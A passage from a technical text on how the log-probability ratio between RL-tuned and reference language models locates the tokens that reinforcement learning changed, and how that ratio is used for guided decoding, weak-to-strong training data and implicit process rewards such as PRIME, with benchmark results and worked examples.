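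Entropy and KL divergence summarise whole distributions, so their values at a position don't depend on which token the model wrote there. In all three model pairs, the histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked almost the same for both models' text, while the log-ratio separated the two sets of text into a positive and a negative tail.

This separation is limited evidence that the tokens in the tails matter for solving problems. For any two models that differ, the average log-ratio is positive over the tuned model's text and negative over the reference model's, so a pair that differed only in politeness would also show two tails. The histograms do confirm that the sign of the log-ratio carries information that entropy and KL discard. Testing whether the tokens in the tails matter requires an experiment that changes them.

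### The replacement experiment

The Qwen team let the base model write and brought in the RL model only at selected tokens:

1. Sample the next token from the base model.
2. Compute its log-ratio. If this is below a negative threshold τ, discard the token and sample one from the RL model.
3. Append the token and repeat until the answer ends.

For comparison, the team also replaced tokens at random, and wherever the KL divergence or the entropy exceeded a threshold. They adjusted the thresholds to compare all the rules at equal replacement rates. The table shows where replacement by log-ratio matched or nearly matched the RL model.

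| RL model | Threshold τ | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements | Accuracy of RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | -0.3 | 10.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| DAPO-32B | -0.5 | 8.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| UniReason-14B | -0.5 | 5.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

Replacing about a tenth of the tokens or fewer was enough. Selecting tokens by KL divergence required clearly more replacements, and selecting them by entropy required even more, up to about 30%. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly. The ranking stayed the same with other versions of KL and entropy.

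The exact percentages are less certain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. For ORZ, accuracy varied between 42.8% and 46.2% at replacement rates from 9.5% to 12.7%, with no consistent trend, and the table shows the highest accuracy.

The log-ratio also has a built-in advantage because it depends on the sampled token, whereas KL and entropy select a position regardless of which token was sampled. In the four-token example from the first section, a KL rule with a low threshold would replace every token at that position, even B, which training had favoured. A log-ratio rule with τ = -0.5 would replace only C, which the base model picks 9.9% of the time. This would reduce C's probability to 0.4%, a tenth of its probability under the RL model, so the rule overshoots the RL model. This design explains part of the difference in replacement counts, but a rule that leaves most of the text alone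 is still useful for steering.

At a replacement rate of about 8%, the entropy rule mostly brought in transition words such as "Thus", "need" and "can", while the KL and log-ratio rules brought in more mathematical terms and symbols. On a few problems, a small number of replacements lowered accuracy at first, apparently because the base model couldn't continue from tokens it would not have chosen. Accuracy recovered as the RL model replaced more tokens. The team later used the same rule to push generation past the RL model.

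### Swapping tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical*, the precursor to this study, ran the two-way swaps described in the first section. It chose the positions to swap by Jensen–Shannon divergence, with thresholds between 0.03 and 0.1 for the Qwen models. Inserting RL tokens shows that they are sufficient for the gain, and removing them shows that they are necessary.

| RL model and test | RL tokens put into base text | Accuracy | Base tokens put into RL text | Accuracy |
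|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8% to over 25% | 5.0% (29 tokens) | 26% to under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8% to over 44% | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 45% to under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.5% (13 tokens) | 5% to over 14% | 4.7% (31 tokens) | 13% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% (230 tokens) | 5% to over 33% | 9.9% (181 tokens) | 32% to under 4.5% |

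These percentages count only the swaps that changed a token. Often both models would have written the same token, and including those cases raises the figure for DAPO from 7.8% to 11.9%. Counting every intervention therefore makes a divergence rule look less efficient than it is. The figures aren't directly comparable with those of the later study, which allowed answers of up to 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

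The team also capped the number of swaps, after which the original model finished the answer. Accuracy rose or fell smoothly as the cap increased, and even the first few swaps had a measurable effect. So no single token decides the outcome, and early changes can lead to a different solution.

It is hard to judge a token's importance by reading it. Most of the base tokens that ruined the RL model's solutions looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most of its occurrences were at low-divergence positions.

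### Why the changes fall on improbable tokens

The Qwen Pilot study attributes this to the size of the training signal. For a sampled token with probability p, the signal is proportional to 2(1 - p), as the first section described. Training multiplies this by the importance ratio and by the answer's advantage, which is its score relative to the group average. If both factors are the same for two tokens, one with probability 0.1 produces a signal of 1.8, 90 times the 0.02 produced by one with probability 0.99.

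Low-probability tokens are also sampled less often, which reduces their total contribution. The average contribution of a token is p × 2(1 - p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so the formula alone doesn't show that low-probability tokens dominate. The team measured this in one step of DAPO training and found that these tokens supplied most of the total signal.

RLVR mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible second or third choices under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* found that where the RL and base models diverged strongly, the RL model's top choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these choices had a base probability below 0.01.

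The team tested top-p sampling during training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DAPO. Even the mild setting of 0.95 hurt performance, and stricter settings hurt it more. This supports the explanation, but top-p sampling also makes the answers less varied, which could itself hurt performance because DAPO learns by comparing different answers to the same problem.

In a second experiment, giving extra weight to improbable tokens raised the same model's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 42.1% with standard DAPO to 43.8%, but a rival method that favours probable tokens also improved it, to 43.1%. The two methods differed more in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 62.3% with extra weight on improbable tokens and 53.6% with the rival method. Improbable tokens may matter more for the variety of solutions than for average accuracy, although the rival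 method also used tighter clipping.

Low-probability tokens are useful only down to a point. Li, Xu and colleagues made training more stable by excluding tokens less than about two millionths as probable as the top token. The tokens needed for RLVR are more probable than these but not nearly certain.

### Weighting the ratio to suppress noise

The extreme tail causes trouble whenever we rank a whole vocabulary by log-ratio. Christian and colleagues found that "junk" tokens, which neither model would ever write, can have very large log-ratios. Their remedy is to multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

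½ (p_tuned + p_ref) × (log p_tuned - log p_ref)

In the four-token example, D has the highest plain log-ratio, at 2.30 compared with 0.41 for B. After weighting, B scores higher than D, at 0.152 compared with 0.013. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, which isn't true of the terms in a KL divergence.

Eight measures were tested on a model with a known change. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with one of ten words, including "respect", "obedience" and "duty". The test counted how many of these words appeared among each measure's ten highest-scoring tokens on nine new prompts. With the chat template used in training, four measures found all ten words. With a different template, two measures tied for first: the mixture-weighted log-ratio and the log-ratio weighted by the tuned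 model's probability alone. The mixture-weighted version was chosen for its symmetry.

The test was easy because the fine-tuned model gave a planted word in answer to every new prompt. RLVR makes subtler changes, and a token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a low weighted score even if it starts a better solution. The weighting also doesn't remove formatting. When Christian and colleagues compared a Llama model with a Gemma model on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest, but the token furthest toward Gemma was the double asterisk that marks bold text, ahead of "Love". The weighted scores also don't add up to a response's log-ratio, so scoring a whole response still requires the plain log-ratio. The weighted scores are best for finding out what a ratio contains.

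### A short test procedure

1. Use the same model as both tuned model and reference, through the programs that will do the real scoring. Every log-ratio should be close to zero. The largest one shows how big a log-ratio must be before it means anything.
2. Let both models answer a set of checkable problems that were not in the training data, sampling from the full distributions. Over many answers, the average log-ratio must be positive for the tuned model's text and negative for the reference model's. If it isn't, look for a mismatch in template or tokenizer.
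3. List the tokens with the highest and lowest mixture-weighted log-ratios. If greetings, layout and stop tokens dominate, try a reference closer to the start of RLVR.
4. Run the replacement experiment at several thresholds, with KL, entropy and random replacement at equal rates. Count only the replacements that change a token.
5. Put the reference model's tokens into the tuned model's text at the same kind of positions, and check that accuracy falls.
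6. Repeat step 4 with replacements allowed only for formatting and stop tokens. If accuracy rises nearly as much as before, the ratio mostly measures how the model presents its answers.

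## Steering generation with the ratio

A ratio that passes these tests can change what a model writes without any further training. At each position, the program adds w times the log-ratio to the tuned model's log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. Collecting the terms gives

log p_guided = (1 + w) log p_tuned - w log p_ref + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting w to 0 gives the tuned model, and any w above 0 extrapolates beyond it, in the direction away from the reference.

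### The decoding loop

For a model that writes from left to right, the loop is short:

1. Run the tuned model on the prompt and the text so far.
2. Run the reference model on exactly the same text.
3. Combine the two sets of log-probabilities with the rule above and apply softmax.
4. Draw a token from the result, with the usual temperature and top-p settings.
5. Append the token to the text that both models read, and repeat until the answer ends.

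Each step takes two forward passes (runs of a network over its input) instead of the usual one. Raw logits give the same result as log-probabilities because the softmax in step 3 removes the constant offset between them.

With w = 1, a token's guided probability is proportional to p_tuned² / p_ref. In the four-token example this gives:

| Token | p_ref | p_tuned | p_tuned² / p_ref | p_guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
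| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.345 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.083 |

B overtakes A, so even greedy decoding now picks a different token. C falls to a third of its probability under the tuned model. D has the largest relative change, rising from 1% to 8.3%, although the reference model almost never picks it. If D's high log-ratio is only noise, sampling now picks D by mistake at one in twelve such positions instead of one in a hundred.

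### What the guidance strength stands for

Chen and colleagues get the rule by applying the derivation behind DPO a second time. They look for the distribution that maximises the implicit reward minus a KL penalty of strength γ, measured from the tuned model instead of the reference. The solution is the decoding rule with w = β/γ, so a large w corresponds to a weak penalty for diverging from the tuned model.

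If the tuned model is the exact optimum for a reward r, its probabilities are proportional to p_ref exp(r/β). Over whole responses, the guided distribution is proportional to p_ref exp((1 + w) r/β), so guidance with w = 1 has the same effect as training with half the KL penalty. In the second section's example, the reference model solved a problem 20% of the time, and the optimal tuned model with β = 0.5 solved it 65% of the time. Guidance with w = 1, or halving β, raises this to 93%.

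The decoding loop does slightly worse than applying the same guidance to whole responses, because it rescales the probabilities at each token without accounting for how much more later guidance can achieve after some tokens than after others. Suppose the reference model picks a suitable method 40% of the time and then succeeds half the time, and always fails with any other method. Guidance with w = 1 raises the tuned model's chance of picking the suitable method from 74% to 92%, and its chance of then succeeding from 88% to 98%. The overall success rate is 90%, compared with 93% for guidance on whole responses.

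We can also read w as extra training. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* proves (Theorem 4.1) that some positive w raises the expected reward unless all responses to the prompt earn the same reward. The proof makes the highly idealised assumptions that the model has a separate logit for every pair of prompt and complete response, and that training follows the exact natural policy gradient, which amounts to the second section's idealised update with step size η.

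In the proof, each update increases the difference between two responses' logits by η times the difference in their rewards, so the total change in logits since the start of training ranks responses in the same order as the reward. Moving slightly further in the same direction changes the expected reward at a rate proportional to the covariance between the reward and that total change. This covariance is positive because the two rank responses in the same order.

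In this setting, guidance after T updates gives exactly the model that (1 + w)T updates would have produced. More guidance would always help, so we can't use the theorem to choose how much to apply. Real training only approximates this update, and its reward may differ from the quality we care about.

In real RLVR runs, log-probabilities still move along nearly straight lines. Wang and colleagues used this to extrapolate from earlier checkpoints of a run. With checkpoints from steps 100 and 200, for example, w = 1 gives an estimate of the model's log-probabilities at step 300. The extrapolated outputs remained good past the point where continued training made the model collapse, and they improved on standard RL by an average of 4.2% on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

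### Guidance for diffusion language models

A diffusion language model generates text by filling in masked positions rather than writing from left to right. It is trained to predict the original words in texts where mask tokens hide a random share of them. Generation starts from an answer made up entirely of masks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, and the program keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and leaves the other positions masked. The model can therefore fill a gap that already has text on both sides.

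Chen and colleagues applied the decoding rule at every such step and named the method Reward-Free Guidance. Both models read the same partly masked text, and the program combines their predictions before deciding which to keep. If a step fills several positions, the program applies the rule to each one separately, which is exact because the models predict the positions independently.

They tested five tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA-Instruct and Dream-Instruct had only instruction tuning. LLaDA-1.5 was trained with a variant of DPO, and d1-LLaDA and diffuCoder with variants of GRPO, with diffuCoder specialised in code. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs). Guidance improved accuracy in all 48 settings (four benchmarks, four models per benchmark and three answer lengths). The table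 shows one model per benchmark with answers of 512 tokens, along with two controls, classifier-free guidance and sharpening.

| Model and benchmark | Tuned model | Classifier-free guidance | Sharpening | Reward-Free Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 84.8% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| LLaDA-Instruct, MATH-500 | 42.6% | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
| Dream-Instruct, MBPP | 64.6% | 64.6% | 66.1% | 70.4% |
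| diffuCoder, HumanEval | 69.5% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 78.7% |

The gains vary widely. LLaDA-1.5 gained half a point on GSM8K, a difference of six or seven problems out of 1,319, while diffuCoder gained more than nine points on HumanEval. Gains as small as LLaDA-1.5's need the statistical checks described in the section on judging reasoning.

The reference was always the base checkpoint of the model's own family. d1-LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 both started from LLaDA-Instruct, so their ratios include instruction tuning as well as the later training. These results show that amplifying post-training as a whole helps, but not that amplifying the RL stage alone would.

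### Two controls and a comparison at equal cost

Classifier-free guidance also takes two passes per step, but both come from the tuned model. One pass sees the prompt, and the other sees a prompt consisting only of masks:

log p_guided = (1 + s) log p(token | prompt) - s log p(token | masked prompt) + constant

This strengthens the influence of the prompt, and s sets how much. Reward-Free Guidance did better in 47 of the 48 settings and tied in the other, where both methods brought Dream-Instruct to 66.5% on HumanEval. The extra pass and the extrapolation are therefore not enough to explain the gains.

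Classifier-free guidance is a weak baseline here, however, because it often made the models worse. It cut Dream-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.6% to 22.8% at a length of 256. Chen and colleagues explain that instruction tuning never masks the prompt, so the tuned model's predictions for a masked prompt are unreliable.

The second control removes the reference term and keeps (1 + w) log p_tuned, which sharpens the distribution by making probable tokens more probable. Over 16 settings at a length of 512, sharpening improved accuracy in eight and reduced it in eight. The full rule beat sharpening in all 16.

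The four-token example helps explain why. Sharpening with w = 1 raises A to 55% and leaves B at about 45%, so A is still the most probable token, whereas the full rule makes B the most probable. Sharpening can never change which token is most probable at a position. The LLaDA models always took the most probable token, so sharpening could only change the order in which the program filled the positions. The reference term can also change the tokens.

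The models also ran in a faster mode that fills two tokens per step. Guidance produced its largest relative gain, 16.1%, in this mode, raising Dream-Instruct's HumanEval score from 37.8% to 43.9%. But guidance in this mode takes as many forward passes as ordinary decoding at one token per step, with which Dream-Instruct scored 62.2%.

The same pattern holds for all eight combinations of model and code benchmark, where guidance in the fast mode scored 3.5 to 18.3 points below ordinary decoding with the same number of passes. On mathematics, guidance changed the scores of the three LLaDA models by no more than a point in either direction and lowered Dream-Instruct's by 6 to 7 points. When a diffusion model still fills several tokens per step, extra passes are better used for more steps. Guidance becomes worthwhile once the model fills one token at a time.

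Varying w within a broad range made little difference in tests of LLaDA-1.5 on the two mathematics benchmarks and Dream-Instruct on the two code benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on a value of w that happened to suit the test problems.

Chen and colleagues also used IFEval to check for damage to general behaviour. This benchmark contains instructions that a program can verify, such as limits on length or format. All four of its measures rose for both models tested. The strictest measure, the share of prompts with every instruction followed, rose from 55.6% to 60.1% for LLaDA and from 55.6% to 57.7% for Dream-Instruct. This is reassuring, but a ratio that includes instruction tuning should improve instruction following. Some of the gain on mathematics and code may also come from following the task's instructions more closely.

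Guidance also compared well with further training. Averaged over the three lengths, LLaDA-Instruct with guidance scored 39.3% on MATH-500 and 54.2% on MBPP, compared with 37.5% and 52.3% for LLaDA-1.5, which took 405 GPU hours to train. d1-LLaDA remained ahead on GSM8K, with 81.8% to 81.0%. Guidance doubles the number of passes for each answer, whereas a single training run improves all later answers without adding computation to each one.

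### Guiding only selected tokens

RLVR leaves most positions almost unchanged, so guiding every token risks disturbing those that were already well chosen. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* therefore guides only selected tokens. It uses the same procedure as the replacement experiment in the previous section, except that it replaces each token whose log-ratio is below the threshold τ with one sampled from the guided distribution instead of from the RL model.

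In the first version, the base model writes the text and the guided distribution supplies the replacements. The team tried five thresholds and two guidance strengths, 0.05 and 0.1, for each of its three model pairs. The best settings beat the RL models on AIME 2024:

| RL model | RL model alone | Base model with guided replacements | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 52.6% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
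| ORZ-32B | 46.2% | 47.5% | 10.1% |
| UniReason-14B | 54.6% | 55.8% | 7.5% |

These are the best of ten settings for each pair, chosen using the same 30 problems on which they were scored. Across all 30 settings, guided replacements beat ordinary ones in 26 but beat the RL model in only 18, of which nine were for DAPO, five for UniReason and four for ORZ. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics, guided replacements beat ordinary ones in 10 of 12 settings. Extrapolation seems to improve on ordinary replacement, but whether it beats the RL model depends on the pair and the settings.

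In the second version, DAPO-32B, rather than the base model, generates the answers and resamples the selected tokens from the guided distribution at strength 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Tokens redrawn | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52.50% |
| -0.5 | 1.8% | 53.96% |
| -0.2 | 5.2% | 55.31% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 55.10% |

Redrawing about one token in twenty produced the full gain, and redrawing four times as many did not increase it. This fits the earlier finding that RLVR makes its important changes at few token positions, although the differences between the last rows are small for a 30-problem test.

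Unlike guidance at every position, selective guidance mostly removes tokens that training made less probable and hardly promotes rare ones. In the four-token example with w = 1 and τ = -0.5, only C triggers a redraw. Its probability falls from 4% to 0.05%, while D's rises from 1% to only 1.3%, compared with 8.3% when the rule applies at every position. Selective guidance is therefore safer when the highest log-ratios are likely to be noise.

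Much of this effect comes from redrawing. Discarding C once and drawing again from the unguided tuned model would already reduce C's probability to 0.16%. At a strength of 0.1, the guided distribution is close to the tuned model's, so part of DAPO-32B's gain may come from redrawing rather than extrapolation. Running the RL model with unguided redraws would separate the two effects.

### Using the ratio of a smaller pair

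The methods so far need a tuned version of the model that writes the text. If only an untuned version exists, a smaller pair can supply the log-ratio. The idea starts from an identity for the large model's logits:

tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits - base logits)

*Proxy tuning* replaces the unknown difference in brackets with the same difference for a small model, for which both versions exist:

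log p_guided = log p_large + a (log p_small tuned - log p_small ref) + constant

The multiplier a corresponds to 1 + w in the earlier notation. With a = 1, the program adds the small pair's change once to an untuned large model, so the result should approximate a tuned large model without going beyond it.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced the method with Llama 2 models. It subtracted the logits of the 7B base model from those of the 7B chat model and added the difference to the logits of larger base models. The combination outperformed the 7B chat model on every test except one toxicity benchmark, where the two differed by 0.1%. The same sum can be read as the small chat model's logits plus the difference between the large and small base models, which adds the benefits of size to a model that is already fine-tuned. Contrastive decoding uses a similar difference between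 large and small models.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary. This lets the difference between the predictions of OLMo2-1B-Instruct and OLMo2-1B steer Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer. The steered model outperformed both the original Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-1B-Instruct.

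These early uses mostly concerned instruction following. Long reasoning is a harder test, because the small pair has to induce planning, checking and backtracking over thousands of tokens. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tried it with a method they call ThinkLogit. The large model was Qwen2.5-32B. The small tuned model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned from 800,000 long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the reference was the 1.5B model from which that training started. With a = 1 and eight answers per problem, the average accuracies were:

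| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model | 16.2% | 18.8% | 51.2% | 47.5% | 28.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.6% | 8.3% | 57.2% | 44.7% | 36.9% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with ThinkLogit | 22.5% | 19.2% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 41.8% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.8% | 35.0% | 76.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% | 75.4% |

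The first four benchmarks test mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests difficult science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. ThinkLogit raised Qwen2.5-32B's average from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%. The clearest evidence comes from science and programming, where the combination beat both models even though the small one was much weaker than the large one. On AIME 2025, the combination was only 0.4 points better than the small model alone, which takes far less compute to run.

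The last row shows that training the large model directly worked much better. ThinkLogit closed 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 examples. An earlier version of the study reported that an improved form of ThinkLogit closed 77% of the gap to s1.1-32B, but that figure used an average score of 44.5% for s1.1-32B. The model's listed scores average 50.5%, which lowers the share to about half.

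The improved form, ThinkLogit-DPO, trains the small model to complement the large one. The small model learns to prefer the large model's correct answers to its own wrong ones, so that its guidance doesn't spoil what the large model already does well. It also learns to prefer its own correct answers to the large model's wrong ones. Training on 10,000 such pairs raised the relative gain to 24.2%. On AMC 2023, accuracy was 63.7% with both kinds of pair and at most 57.2% with either kind alone. All the pairs came from mathematics problems, and accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench fell slightly, from 54.1% with plain ThinkLogit to 52.4%.

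Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues made the large model continue by inserting "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it often repeated the same conclusion without becoming more accurate.

Two further experiments used small models that RL had trained, so the ratio reflected RL alone. The gains were smaller but consistent:

| Large model | Small tuned model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
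|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | 14.6% to 17.5% | 8.3% to 11.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 45.8% to 47.5% | 35.0% to 37.9% |

The second row is more striking because the large model was already a strong reasoner and the small one was much weaker. The difference between two weak models can evidently still help guide a strong one. However, the gains are about one problem or less on each 30-problem test.

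ThinkLogit also worked across model families by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. The same small Qwen pair improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on MATH-500 by up to 25.9 points.

In the earlier version of the study, guidance from the first token caused repetitive text, so Zhang and colleagues let the large model write 100 tokens alone before guidance began. Waiting much longer brought back the large model's short answers and lowered accuracy. On AMC 2023, a = 1 worked best among values from 0.5 to 1.5.

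### Turning guided text into training data

Guided decoding can also produce examples for training another model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) does this for weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of improving a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The weak model's ordinary answers contain errors and quirks that the strong model would copy, so guiding decoding with the weak model's log-ratio should give better examples.

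The method uses a form of contrastive decoding, which the first section introduced as a comparison of a large and a small model. Here the two models are the weak model after and before preference training, so the contrast is the implicit reward. Each token's score is

(1 - c) × log-ratio + c × log p_tuned

where c lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the score by c turns it into the decoding rule with w = (1 - c)/c. The division also changes the temperature, so c = 0.5 is equivalent to w = 1 at temperature 2. As c approaches 0, the score becomes the log-ratio alone, and the program picks tokens purely for their implicit reward.

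In the four-token example, that would rank D first. The method prevents this with the same kind of probability cutoff that the original contrastive decoding uses. A cutoff at a tenth of the top token's probability, for instance, would exclude both C and D.

Lower values of c produced text with higher implicit rewards, as the formula predicts. Scores from a separate reward model also stayed high for c up to 0.5, then dropped sharply as the contrast weakened. The distribution of answer lengths barely changed with c, so length doesn't explain the difference.

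The strong model is first trained to imitate the guided answers. It is then trained with DPO, using a guided answer as the preferred response and one of its own as the rejected one. In the experiments, 3B models supervised 7B to 8B models from the same family. The table shows average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare chat answers.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
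|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating ordinary answers from the tuned weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitating guided answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitating guided answers, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which use the same weak model and type of training and differ only in decoding. Ordinary answers barely helped, while guided ones raised the average by 12.8 points for Qwen and 10.2 for Llama.

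Some of the final improvement probably comes from longer answers. After both stages, Qwen's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was up 21.7 points, but the gain was only 10.7 points when corrected for length. Accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark changed by less than half a point for both models, as we would expect when the ratio comes from general preference training. Improving reasoning would require a weak pair whose difference reflects reasoning.

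### Costs in compute and memory

When both models are the same size, guidance doubles the number of forward passes and the memory needed for parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, two 32B models need about 128 GB for their parameters alone, compared with 64 GB for one. The delay per token need not double if the two models run in parallel on separate hardware.

Guiding only 5% of the tokens saves almost none of this computation. The program needs the log-ratio of every sampled token to decide which ones to redraw, so both models must process the whole text. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* lists the need for two models as a main limitation and suggests parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a remedy. This kind of fine-tuning stores the changes in a small add-on, so one copy of the base model could serve as the tuned model with the add-on switched on and as the reference with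 it off. That would save memory but would not reduce the number of forward passes.

A small pair is much cheaper, and the main cost is then the length of the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the following on two GPUs:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | With ThinkLogit | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in memory | 32B | 35B | 32B |
| Tokens per second | 10.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,167 | 6,071 | 5,446 |
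| Seconds per answer | 115 | 798 | 598 |

The two extra models reduced generation speed by 25%, partly because the program ran all three models one after another. Answers took seven times as long, mainly because they contained five times as many tokens. The fully trained model wrote answers of similar length in three quarters of the time and was much more accurate, so ThinkLogit makes most sense when training the large model isn't possible.

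*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* notes that contrastive decoding also doesn't yet work fully with the usual techniques for speeding up generation. Using guidance only to produce training data limits the extra computation to that stage, and the trained model then runs alone. Extrapolating the parameters instead of the outputs likewise leaves a single model to run. Wang and colleagues alternated this extrapolation with ordinary RL and matched the performance of standard RL while training 6.1 times as fast.

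## Using the ratio as a training reward

If the log-ratio is used as a reward during training, the finished model can generate text without running a second model alongside it. The ratio also gives a score for every token. The checking program in RLVR gives only one score per answer, so GRPO gives every token in a correct solution the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps that the model later corrected.

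### Step scores from final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one usually requires a label for every step. To label a step automatically, researchers commonly cut the solution off after that step, have a model finish it several times, and count how often the final answer is right. With ten steps per solution and eight completions per step, labeling one solution takes 80 extra completions.

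Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtained step scores from labels on final answers alone. They trained a language model as a scorer. Its score for a complete response is

r = β log(p_scorer / p_ref)

and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

loss = -[l log σ(r) + (1 - l) log(1 - σ(r))]

l is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign.) The score of a step is then β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The scorer can also be trained with DPO on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution.

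The step scores follow from the soft-value equation in the second section. At any point in a solution, their running total lies between the average and the highest score of the reference model's possible endings, approaching the average for large β and the highest for small β. The scorer itself assigns these scores, so any errors in its scores for complete solutions carry over to the step scores.

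We also can't read σ(r) as the probability that an answer is correct. The ratio p_scorer / p_ref averages 1 over the reference model's responses, because both models' probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time and all correct responses score alike. Their ratio is then at most 1/0.9. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, this limits r to about 0.005 and σ(r) to about 50.1%, even though all these responses are correct. The scores are only suitable for comparing solutions to the same problem.

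The scorer was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the reference model, on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. In the test, three models wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500. The scorer rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step and picked the highest-rated solution. The table shows accuracy with 64 solutions per problem, except in the last column, which shows the average over all three models and over 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

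| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | 39.1% |
| Trained on simulated step labels | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |

The main advantage of the cross-entropy version is that it needs less computation. Collecting the simulated labels and training on them took 38.8 times as much, and the cross-entropy version was still slightly more accurate on average. For the 70B model, however, the cross-entropy scorer did worse with 64 candidates than with 4 (67.2% compared with 70.6%). A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well.

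Another experiment weakens the case for using the ratio. When Yuan and colleagues left out the reference model in both training and scoring, so that the score was just the scorer's log-probability, the average was 50.3%, almost the same as before. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also scoring by log-probability alone, reached 45.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a good step often has high probability under both models, in which case subtracting the reference model's log-probability hides the step's quality. The test also measured only whether the scorer picked solutions with correct final answers, so it is weak evidence about whether low step scores mark the actual errors.

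Training a model to score answers can make it worse at generating them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the MATH-500 problems before training as a scorer, 25.8% after DPO training and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. Razin and colleagues' proof, described in the second section, allows for this. It is therefore safer to use such a scorer to reward another model than to generate text.

### PRIME: updating the scorer during RL

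A fixed scorer becomes less reliable as RL changes the text it has to judge, and implicit rewards are especially sensitive to new wording. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced, keeps training the scorer alongside the policy. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes it, each round has these steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
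2. The scorer trains on these answers with the cross-entropy loss above.
3. The scorer's log-ratio against the reference gives every token a reward.
4. For both the token rewards and the final marks, PRIME subtracts the average of the other answers in the group. The two results add up to the advantage.
5. The policy trains on these advantages and writes the next batch.

For example, if one answer out of four is correct, step 4 uses the final marks to give it an advantage of 1 and the other three -1/3 each. The token rewards then distinguish between parts of the same answer.

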